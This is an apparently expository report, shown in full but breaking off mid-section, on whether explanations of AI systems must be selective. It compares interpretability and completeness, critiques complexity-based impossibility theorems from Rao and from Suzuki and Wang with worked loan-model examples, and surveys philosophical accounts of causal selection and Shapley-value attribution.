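# Whether explanations of AI systems are necessarily selective, and what incompleteness implies for judging understanding

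## What is an explanation of an AI system, and what would a complete one be?

An explanation of an AI system is a description of a model, or of one of its decisions, meant to help a person understand why the model behaves as it does. A rejected loan applicant may want one to learn what to change before applying again. The companies that build the most advanced models also want explanations of their own products, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every one of them now has a team working on the problem. The research is called interpretability or explainable AI, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

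Everyday explanations leave things out. We need to know what a complete explanation would look like before we can judge whether the omissions are unavoidable, and how much they matter when someone claims to understand an AI system or claims that the system understands something.

### Why a model's builders cannot read off its reasons

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". In older, rule-based software, programmers wrote the rules that determine every output. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions. The most successful machine-learning models are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the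 products and passes on a result. Training adjusts these weights, which make up most of the model's parameters, until the outputs match a large set of examples.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students come to understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

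ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018, *Explaining Explanations*). A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years per image. Philosophers call a computation epistemically opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

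Someone who did get through all 10 billion steps would know the value of every neuron but still not know what any of those values stood for. According to Beisbart and Räz, the difficulty is that scientists cannot easily match the activity of so many interacting neurons to features people recognize in the data, such as an ear or a whisker.

### The complete explanation that nobody can use

Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by their interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well an explanation describes a system's internals in a way that humans can understand, which requires a description simple enough for the person and a vocabulary that means something to them. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the system's operation. An explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate what the system will do in more situations, and a fully complete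 one would let someone work out the model's behaviour for every input in a stated scope.

A complete explanation of a neural network always exists. As Gilpin and colleagues observe, revealing all the parameters and mathematical operations is enough to provide one. Some developers publish these, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate the model's output for any input, but this doesn't tell them why the model produces that output.

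One group of philosophers, Erasmus and colleagues, would count even a list of 50 million numbers as an explanation. On their view, a network is a web of causes and tracing those causes explains the output, but the explanation is too complex to understand without further interpretation. Beisbart and Räz find this strained, because computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand the model and do not seem to have an explanation that they want interpreted. Ordinary usage supports Beisbart and Räz, but the extreme case is still worth keeping because it shows that completeness alone is easy to achieve, while completeness in a form that a person can understand is hard.

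A complete explanation can sometimes be short enough to read. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play. For a program that only follows those three rules, the rules are a complete explanation that a child could read. Such a program is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no comparably short list for the game of Go. How short a complete description can be depends on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object), and there are proofs that short explanations of complicated models must fall short somewhere.

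The words "behaviour" and "scope" in the definition also matter. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) reviews 361 papers on explanation methods and divides completeness into two kinds. Output-completeness is how far an explanation agrees with the model's outputs, and reasoning-completeness is how far it describes the model's internal workings.

Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, an example that Seiller (2026) uses in *Mathematical Informatics* for a different purpose, shows that a description can be output-complete without being reasoning-complete. The algorithm replaces the first number with the second and the second with the remainder from dividing the first by the second, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. Starting from 48 and 18, it gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.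 This description determines the output for every pair of positive whole numbers, but it doesn't specify how a given machine finds the remainders, which could be by repeated subtraction or another method. Disclosing a whole network is complete in both senses, but it leaves out the training data and so doesn't explain why the weights came out as they did.

For years, many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of networks, hoped to turn the unreadable complete explanation into a readable one. Two prominent teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully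 understand models' mechanisms to research that can help safety work within about 18 months.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

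These numbers may not conflict as much as they seem to. Researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing what the whole network will do, and they still predict the network's behavior poorly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that how and why models behave in certain ways is often difficult to predict, even for their developers.

### Five kinds of explanation

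In practice, people get selective explanations, which show only some of the factors or mechanisms behind a behaviour. Five kinds are common.

- A feature attribution gives each input factor a number for its contribution to an output, for instance a large negative number for a loan applicant's debts. It leaves out how the factors combine, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that a list of attributions does not in itself provide a way to predict an output from an input.
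- A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that someone fits to imitate the complex one, either in general or near one input. One can run it and compare its predictions with the original's, but it need not show anything of how the original reached them.
- A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the decision: with smaller debts, the applicant would have got the loan. It omits the other changes that would have worked equally well, along with the rule that makes them work.
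- A circuit description picks out part of a network's internal machinery, some of its neurons and the connections between them, as what carries out a given task, such as detecting cars. It leaves out whatever the rest of the network adds to that task, and everything the network does on other tasks.
- A chain of thought is the text in which a language model sets out steps before its answer. It shows the steps that the model writes down and omits any computation that stays internal, of which there may be more in newer models: Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

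Attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations: a separate method produces them after training, without changing the model. One simple way to get an attribution for an image is to cover a patch of the picture, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. LIME, a surrogate method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula approximates the model near that input.

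### One decision or the whole model

The restriction to "near that input" is important because an explanation can be local or global. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, and global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general. They suggest that local interpretability suits someone who needs to justify one decision, while global interpretability suits someone looking for bias.

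For example, suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income minus twice their debts, in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores above 10, except that applicants under 25 must score above 20. A 30-year-old with an income of 40 and debts of 18 scores 4, so the model rejects the application. With debts of 14, this person would have scored 12 and got the loan. A surrogate fitted to slightly altered copies of this applicant, all aged around 30, could produce the rule "approve above 10".

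That rule completely explains the model's decisions about applicants aged 25 and over. For a 24-year-old with a score of 15, the rule predicts approval, but the model rejects the application. Nauta and colleagues note that a set of explanations of single decisions can together form a global explanation, but here the set would have to include some applicants under 25.

### Complete, faithful and easy to grasp

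People often confuse these three properties. An explanation is faithful if what it says about how the model works is true, even if it leaves things out. "Your debts lowered your score" is faithful to the lender's model but very incomplete. "We turned you down because of your postcode" is just as easy to understand, but false. A table listing the outcome for every possible combination of age, income and debts would be complete, but far too long to read. It would also be unfaithful if someone presented it as the way the model decides, because the model doesn't look outcomes up in a table.

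Someone who knows about the age rule might leave it out and say "you need a score above 10". This is an idealization, a simplification that its user knows is false of the thing it describes but uses because it helps understanding. It would serve most of the lender's customers well, but not a 24-year-old. Gilpin and colleagues attach an ethical condition to such simplifications.

The technical literature also sometimes conflates these properties. Gilpin and colleagues define completeness as describing a system accurately, which mixes how much an explanation covers with whether it is true. Nauta and colleagues separate the two, defining correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth", and they treat an explanation's size and its plausibility to users as further separate properties. Subhash and colleagues measure ease by the mental effort an explanation demands,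 but concede that the formulas in use mostly measure size.

The distinction matters when researchers test explanations. Some of the papers Nauta and colleagues review warn that studies asking people to rate explanations favour simple ones that match the raters' expectations over ones closer to what the network does. A high rating is therefore decent evidence that an explanation is easy to grasp, but weak evidence that it is faithful or complete.

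Doshi-Velez and Kim use "incompleteness" to mean a gap in how people specified the problem, such as a notion of fairness too abstract to write into the system, whereas this report uses it to mean a gap in an explanation.

### Whose understanding?

"Understanding" can mean a person's understanding of the system or the system's understanding of its subject.

A person's understanding can take several forms. Beisbart and Räz separate understanding why something happened, which requires explanatory information, from understanding a whole domain, which may not require any explanation. Some philosophers add that even understanding why requires abilities as well as an explanation, such as being able to see roughly what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. This fits the fully disclosed network fairly well, because its owner can find out what the model will do only by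 running it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose experiments that test something close to this ability. In one, people see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, they also see the output and must say what would have to change to get a different one.

The system's understanding concerns what the model has learned about cats, tumours or arithmetic. Right answers do not prove that it understands, because it may rely on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases without depending on what makes them right. Gilpin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced shortcuts by training several versions of one network on pictures with the object's name printed across them, varying how reliable the name was. Some of the networks came to depend on the text, and such a network can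 label pictures of cats correctly by reading the word "cat".

A person can understand such a network very well, including that it reads captions, while the network understands little or nothing about cats. Conversely, a network might track exactly what makes a mole cancerous even though nobody can explain how.

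## Must an explanation leave something out?

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of complicated models cannot be complete, and concluded, "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the model, and people could keep the explanation and throw the model away.

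Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, which gives an output for every input, so anything it omits can make some of its outputs wrong. Other kinds of explanation, such as "your debts lowered your score", can omit things and still be true. Leblanc (2023) blurs this difference in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* by listing "Explanations are necessarily wrong" as a general problem and counting explanations that cover only some aspects of a model among the wrong ones.

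Rudin's argument also has a gap, because two models can behave identically even if one is much harder to read. A network with 50 million weights might compute exactly the lender's rule about income, debts and age. That one-sentence rule would then be a complete and correct explanation of the network's behaviour. Rudin partly anticipates this, adding in brackets that the original model would in that case be interpretable. But the network would still consist of 50 million unreadable numbers, even though its behaviour had a readable description. So the argument works only for models whose behaviour has no readable description, and it gives no reason to think that such models are common.

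### Most functions have no short description

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that for certain decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. In one example, a mortgage lender's network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and their weights would be of little use to anyone. An explanation that names only the top one or two leaves out the rest, which also contributed, and a decision based on the top two alone might have gone the other way.

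Yampolskiy generalizes from the example by treating explanation as a kind of lossless compression, like zipping a file. The explanation must be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No lossless method can shorten every file, because there are more long files than short ones.

Even among small models, almost none of the possible ones have a short, complete explanation. A model that approves or rejects people on the basis of 20 yes/no questions can receive 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. It assigns a decision to each set, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models, if we count two models as the same when they always agree. There are fewer than 2^1,001 explanations of at most 1,000 bits, which is about 140 characters of plain text. Even if every one of them perfectly described a different model, the share of models with a complete explanation that short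 would be below 1 in 2^1,047,575. With a limit of a million bits, the length of a short book, the share would still be below 1 in 2^48,575.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same point about systems that process language. They regard an explanation as an approximation of the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition. If there are fewer explanations than models, some models must share an explanation, and it cannot be accurate for all of them. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

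For most functions, no short explanation is close to accurate. Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that, for a yes/no function picked at random, every sufficiently short explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. In the example with 20 questions, the chance that any explanation of up to 1,000 bits does better is below 1 in 2^188,000.

Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full table of decisions, but that claim is too strong. An explanation could list the decisions for half of the possible applicants and, for the rest, give whichever decision is more common among them. It would be wrong about at most a quarter of all possible applicants, and usually fewer. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the table, which easily covers the example.

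However, developers don't pick models at random. They train them to fit patterns in data, and patterns make short descriptions possible. The counting argument therefore shows that unexplainable functions vastly outnumber explainable ones, but not that any model in use is unexplainable. Yampolskiy's version has the same weakness, because most files that people care about can be compressed even though some files cannot.

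### A simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao's complexity gap theorem is about a particular model rather than a typical one. Rao treats the model, f, and its explanation, g, as functions from inputs to outputs. Their Kolmogorov complexities, K(f) and K(g), are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs that compute them. According to the theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

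The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose g is simpler than f but gives the same output for every input.
2. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. So K(f) is no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

This is correct, even without the constant, but it is close to a restatement of the definition. K(f) measures the complexity of the model's behaviour, not the number of its weights, so the theorem has no consequences for a huge network that computes a simple rule. For the lender, "approve above 10" must be wrong about some applicant, because the real rule has an extra clause for applicants under 25, and we are assuming that no program as short as the simple rule computes the real one.

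Rao correctly extends the result to worst-case error, the largest disagreement between the model and the explanation on any input. Only finitely many programs have a given length, and any program too short to compute f disagrees with it on some input. So even the best of these short programs has a worst-case error above zero. For a yes/no decision, the worst-case error is then the maximum possible, because any wrong answer is completely wrong.

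But worst-case error is a harsh standard, because an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a million scores the same as one that is wrong about everybody.

Rao tries to say more about smooth models, whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. One result implies that the error of any explanation of such a model shrinks only slowly as the explanation gets longer, especially if the model has many inputs. That can't be true of all smooth models, because the lender's score, income minus twice debts, is smooth and has an exact one-line description. A table is always enough to approximate a smooth model. If we divide each input into ten intervals and record one output for each combination, we need 100 numbers for a model with two inputs and 10^20 for a model with twenty. Some smooth models are so irregular that no explanation much shorter than such a table is adequate.

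### Errors on inputs that never occur

Most users would care more about average error, which weights each input by how often it occurs. Rao claims that any explanation simpler than the model also has an average error above zero. This is true if every input has some chance of occurring, because the input that the explanation gets wrong then adds to the average.

Rao's proof fails in the remaining case, where some inputs never occur. Rao argues that if a simpler function matched the model on every input that does occur, then that function plus a list of corrections for the other inputs would describe the model more briefly than its shortest description, which is impossible. But the corrections can take up as much space as the simpler function saves.

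A counterexample shows that the claim itself is false, not just the proof. Suppose the first question in the earlier model with 20 yes/no questions is "Is the applicant a company?" The model rejects everyone who isn't a company. For companies, it follows an arbitrary table with 524,288 entries, one for each set of answers to the other 19 questions. For almost all such tables, the shortest program for the model is roughly 524,288 bits long. But if no company ever applies, the explanation "it rejects everyone" has an average error of zero.

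Explanations can therefore be far simpler than the model and still be right every time anyone checks. Another of Rao's theorems supports the same conclusion. The length of a good explanation depends on how much of the space of possible inputs the data occupy, and real data often occupy only a small part. If a model has 1,000 inputs but the data vary in only about ten independent ways, the length grows with an exponent of about 10 rather than 1,000.

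A simpler explanation's errors can matter more when the inputs change. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, repeats the claim that such an explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and proves that a modest shift in the inputs can expose the errors. Suppose an explanation's average loss differs from the model's by at most 0.01, but in some region its loss is higher by 0.5. If a fifth of the inputs now come from that region and the rest are distributed as before, the explanation's average loss exceeds the model's by at least 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.09. For the lender, the region might be applicants under 25, and an advertising campaign at a university might cause the shift.

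### Good models of complicated things

Rao's theorem compares a model with its explanation but gives no reason why a model should be complicated. Suzuki and Wang (2026) give one in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, where they prove that if the right answers are complicated and the model is good at giving them, a complete explanation of the model has to be long. Their inequality involves three quantities for an input x and the right output y.

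- The surprise of y is −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y. If the probability is 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits. A good model has low surprise.
- L is the length, in bits, of a complete explanation of how the model responds to x. Suzuki and Wang call such an explanation "completely faithful". They require that a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes.
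- C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of y, the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.

The inequality is:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here c is a fixed negative number that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. Ignoring the small terms, surprise plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the right output. The same relation holds for averages over many inputs.

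To prove this, Suzuki and Wang build a program for y out of the explanation. The interpreter reads the explanation and computes the probability of each output. The program then divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, each as wide as that output's probability. Any number inside y's segment identifies y. Narrower segments require numbers with more digits, and a segment of width 1/8 requires about three binary digits. In general, the number of digits is the surprise of y plus at most four.

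So the interpreter, the explanation and this number form a program that produces y. The term 2 log₂(L + 1) accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the number begins, and c covers the interpreter and the other fixed parts. The total must be at least C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2^−2000. The surprise is 2,000 bits, which leaves 8,000 for the explanation and its end marker. The marker takes about 26 bits, so if we ignore c, the explanation needs at least 7,974 bits. ASCII, a standard code for plain English text, uses 7 bits per character. At that rate, 7,974 bits is roughly 1,140 characters, or about 200 words, which most people could read in a minute.

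Ignoring c also makes the inequality look stronger than it is. Suzuki and Wang's proof subtracts the length of the interpreter three times, and a program that could turn English sentences into exact probabilities would surely be much longer than 8,000 bits, so the inequality doesn't require any explanation at all in this example. This matters in practice because a reader's background knowledge plays the same role as the interpreter. A chess player, for example, can follow a much shorter explanation of a chess move than a beginner can.

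### Quantities that nobody can compute

The inequality matters only if the complexity of the right outputs is far greater than the model's surprise.

In the first case, the task is to produce 10,000 random coin flips. A typical sequence has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. A perfect model gives every sequence a probability of 2^−10,000, so the surprise of any sequence is also 10,000 bits, which leaves nothing for the explanation to account for. Indeed, "every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation of the model.

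In the second case, the task is to recite one particular sequence of 10,000 random bits, like a very long password. A model that does this with certainty has zero surprise. If we ignore c again, a complete explanation needs at least 9,973 bits, or about 1,425 characters, so it more or less has to contain the sequence.

Suzuki and Wang use a case like the password to prove that complexity can exceed uncertainty by any amount. They acknowledge that if the complexity of the outputs is replaced with their uncertainty, the inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations. A language model's answers presumably lie between the two extremes. Much of the wording could easily have been different, as with the coin flips, while many of the facts could not, as with the password, but nobody knows the proportions.

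No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can find upper limits, since any method that compresses a text to 5,000 bits shows that the text's complexity is not much more than that. But the inequality requires a lower limit, and a shorter program that no one has thought of may always exist. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed system of axioms cannot prove that any particular object's complexity exceeds a certain level.

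Suzuki and Wang therefore argue from history. If a short program could produce good text, the limit would not be a problem. But programs wrote poorly until developers built very large models, so Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no such short program exists. This is a reasonable guess, though earlier programs might have failed because they lacked computing power rather than because they were short.

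AlphaZero is a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short training program and the rules of the game are enough to produce it, given plenty of computing time, so by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity it contains hardly any information beyond what was in that short program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this conclusion clearly wrong as an account of what AlphaZero learned, and argues that an observer with limited computing power can find much more structure in data than the process that generated them contains.

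The same example is a problem for using these theorems as a limit on explanation. "Run this training program and see what comes out" is short and complete, and anyone with enough computers could use it to work out every move, but it doesn't explain any of them. A human reader has very little time, whereas Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program can run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. If they had counted only programs that run quickly, the minimum length might have been much greater, so models that pass their test may still have no explanation that a person could use.

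### When "refused with certainty" is complete

The inequality doesn't constrain explanations of a single yes/no decision, because the output "refused" has a complexity of a few bits at most. If the lender's model rejects the 30-year-old applicant with probability 1, then "refused with certainty" is a complete explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, since the interpreter can compute the probabilities of both outputs from it. Yet it doesn't explain why the model rejected the applicant.

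This restriction is serious because people most often want explanations of individual decisions about loans, jobs and bail. It also shows that a complete description of a system's behaviour isn't always an explanation, at least when it covers only a single input. Loan applicants want to know what would have happened if their debts had been smaller, which depends on how the system handles other inputs.

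One could also apply the inequality to the whole model by treating all its decisions as a single long output. For the model with 20 questions, this output is the full table of 1,048,576 decisions. The inequality then implies, much as Rao's theorem does, that a complete explanation of the model can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the table.

Suzuki and Wang suggest another way to strengthen the demand, by counting the model's internal states as part of the output. The output for the rejected applicant is then "refused" plus the value of every neuron in the network, possibly millions of numbers. "Refused with certainty" is no longer complete, because an explanation has to determine all the values. The inequality still applies unchanged. This brings the result closer to reasoning-completeness, which concerns a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

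How long the explanation must be now depends on which states we include. If we add only the lender's score, then "refused, with a score of 4" is complete. If we add every neuron, the explanation may have to be enormous, and few people who ask why a network rejected an application want the value of every neuron. Including only the states that matter to the decision would be more useful, but the theorem gives no way to identify them.

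### Explanations that leave nothing out

Models simple enough to read are the clearest exception to the claim that explanations must be incomplete. In Rao's framework, if a model's shortest program is within the reader's limit, a perfect explanation is too. Yampolskiy likewise exempts tic-tac-toe and other narrow tasks.

Some of these models can handle important tasks. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The three rules fully explain their own predictions, though not those of COMPAS. Their accuracy suggests that this task never needed a complicated model, which is why Rudin wants readable models to replace black boxes in such decisions.

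Even a readable model does not reveal everything about itself. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but have almost the same line of best fit. A person who knows the line can work out every prediction, so it fully explains the model's behaviour, but they can't tell which of the four datasets it came from.

Another exception is a large network that has learned a compact rule, as a small network did when researchers trained it to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The rule can be short however many weights the network has, but finding it is difficult. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no general method can determine whether a network has a short description that we have missed. Some networks may therefore have complete, readable explanations that nobody ever discovers.

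Explanations can also be complete if their scope is narrow. *Why Not?* (2026) describes a system that explains the plans of a mission-planning program. When a user asks why the plan leaves out a task, the system forces the task into the plan, finds that no valid plan exists, and lists the constraints responsible. Together, the listed constraints must be enough to rule the task out, and removing any one of them must make it possible again.

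Suppose a drone has a three-hour battery, surveying either of two sites takes two hours, and the operator insists on site B. The answer to "Why not site A?" is that the operator requires site B and the battery won't last long enough for both. There might be many other constraints, such as weather and airspace, but the explanation is complete without them because they don't affect the answer to this question.

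This works well for a planner because its constraints are already written in terms people understand. Explanations of neural networks are harder to limit this way. Rao proved that explanations of a smooth model near one input can be very short. If the tolerated error is large enough, or the neighbourhood small enough, the explanation can be a single number. For the lender, "the score is 4, give or take 1" is true of everyone with the same income as the rejected applicant and debts within 500 of theirs. But that explanation is hardly better than "refused with certainty".

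For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small regions and lets the explanation give a separate value for each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store these values. The theorem is therefore reliable only for very small neighbourhoods. Jacovi and Goldberg more modestly propose measuring how faithful an explanation method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, instead of asking whether it is faithful everywhere.

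### What the proofs establish

These proofs establish a conditional result. If no description in a given language and within a given length computes all of a model's outputs, then every explanation within those limits either fails to specify the output for some input or gets one wrong. The proof is sound, and the condition holds for almost all possible functions.

Whether the condition holds for today's large networks is an empirical question that probably no proof can settle. It would be surprising if a page of English could determine everything a modern language model will write, and people's long failure to write programs with the same abilities by hand is some evidence that it can't. But this is a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem. Both Rao and Suzuki and Wang tell regulators to plan on imperfect explanations, and that advice depends on the conjecture as well as on the mathematics.

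The answer about the drone leaves out nothing that bears on the question, so the stronger claim, that every explanation of every decision must leave out something relevant, is false. The theorems imply that an explanation must contain falsehoods only if it is a surrogate that has to give an answer for every input. An explanation in words can instead stop when its author knows no more or the reader wants no more detail.

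## What decides which parts are shown?

Philosophers studied how people choose what to include in an explanation long before anyone wanted explanations of neural networks. They call this choice causal selection, which means picking one or two of an event's many causes to mention.

### One crash, many causes

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis uses the example of a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, and another car was coming round a blind corner. If any one of these had been missing, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each had its own causes, and the full history includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history.

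On this view, a mechanic who blames the tyre and a police officer who blames the drink may agree about what happened but differ about which part of the history matters for their purposes. Lewis lists seven ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory, and falsehood is only one of them. An explanation can also say too little, repeat what the listener already knows, bury the useful part in a jumble, or address the wrong question.

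In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) calls the complete explanation of an event its "ideal explanatory text." This text would cover every link in the network of causes behind the event, with the mechanisms and laws involved, at every level of analysis, and it might be infinitely long. Nobody tries to write one, and Railton thinks scientists instead want to be able to fill in any part of it. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about the text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" reduces it a little, and a physics textbook reduces it much more.

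For a neural network's decision, the full list of weights and operations would be only one level of this text. Higher levels would cover, for example, what groups of neurons do together.

Neither Railton nor Lewis offers a rule for choosing what information to give. Railton says we tailor it to the context. In an earlier paper, which Woodward quotes in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Lewis declined to discuss the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one cause.

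### Every "why" has a "rather than"

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, builds selection into the theory. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

- the topic, which is the fact to explain
- the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives that could have happened instead
- the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason the person wants.

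"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can therefore express several questions. If we want to know why he ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple, but to explain why he ate it rather than refusing, we need his motives. The same question can also be answered with different kinds of reasons. We could answer "Why does blood circulate?" by saying that the heart pumps it or that the body needs oxygen.

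A rejected loan applicant who asks "Why?" might want to know why the model rejected them rather than approving them, or why it rejected them rather than their neighbour. Or they might want to know which facts the model used, which of those facts they could change, or why the bank adopted such a model.

*A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) reports Germund Hesslow's view that people explain something by comparing it with a contrast case and picking a cause that differs between the two. Suppose lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a forest fire. We would pick the lightning if we compared the forest with itself a day earlier, but the dry leaves if we compared it with a damp forest hit by the same storm. Oxygen was also necessary, but we wouldn't pick it in either comparison because it was present in all the cases. Woodward reports that Cheng and Novick (1991) found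 in experiments that people don't judge a factor to be a cause at all if it is always present.

In van Fraassen's theory, context determines which kinds of reason count as relevant, even witches' spells, and whether the answer is any good is judged later. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that a purely pragmatic theory cannot accommodate objective relevance. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) takes up this dispute. The objection is less of a problem for AI models than for history or medicine, because anyone with access to a model can change an input, run it again and see whether the output depends on that input. For example, a model that has no information about star signs can't have rejected anyone because of their star sign.

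### The causes that people prefer

Miller (2018) brought this literature into explainable AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 social science publications. Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. According to the survey, people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause. They tend to choose causes that are abnormal, recent, under someone's control or in breach of a social norm. To explain a fatal highway accident, for example, people are more likely to mention an unexpected lane change than that the car was going 75 mph.

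A well-known experiment isolates the effect of norms on judgments of cause. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, and the receptionist has repeatedly reminded them. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith both take pens. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen. Participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agree that each person caused the problem.

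Both people did the same thing, and the problem depended equally on both actions, but Woodward reports that the professor's action gets the higher rating. In a control version, which McHugh (2024) reproduces in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, professors are also allowed to take pens, so researchers can check whether the rule causes the difference in ratings.

Icard and colleagues, whose work Woodward discusses, proposed a formula for these judgments. It gives each cause a score:

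score = (how often the cause is absent × its necessity) + (how often it is present × its sufficiency)

Necessity is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect.

For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $40,000, and also anyone who earns at least $30,000 and has at most $5,000 of debt. The lender rejects an applicant who earns $32,000 and has $8,000 of debt. They were rejected because they both earned less than $40,000 and had more than $5,000 of debt. Suppose also that all applicants earn at least $30,000, 80% earn less than $40,000, 20% have more than $5,000 of debt, and income and debt are unrelated.

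Each cause was necessary for the rejection. Low income would be sufficient only for the 20% of people with high debt, so its score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. High debt would be sufficient for the 80% with low income, so its score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The formula predicts that people will blame the debt, the less common cause.

The prediction reverses when either cause would have been enough. An applicant with an income of 45 and debt of 4 would qualify on either ground alone, so neither is necessary. The scores are then 0.2 for the high income and 0.8 for the low debt, and we would expect people to cite the low debt, which is the more common cause. Woodward reports that experiments have found both patterns and argues that these habits are often useful, for instance because they may direct attention to the factor that would be best to change. But Woodward adds that people sometimes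 pick causes that don't serve their goals.

### Compared with whom?

Methods for explaining AI are also selective, although their users may not notice. Much like Hesslow's account, many attribution methods need a reference case, which they compare with the input.

Shapley values show how much the reference case matters. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a team's winnings among its members, and SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses them to divide a model's output among its inputs. The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, measuring the change in output each time. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a factor's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the two applicants' outputs.

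Approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. The rejected applicant has an income of 32 and debt of 8. Comparing this applicant with each of three reference applicants, all of whom the lender would approve, gives three different explanations.

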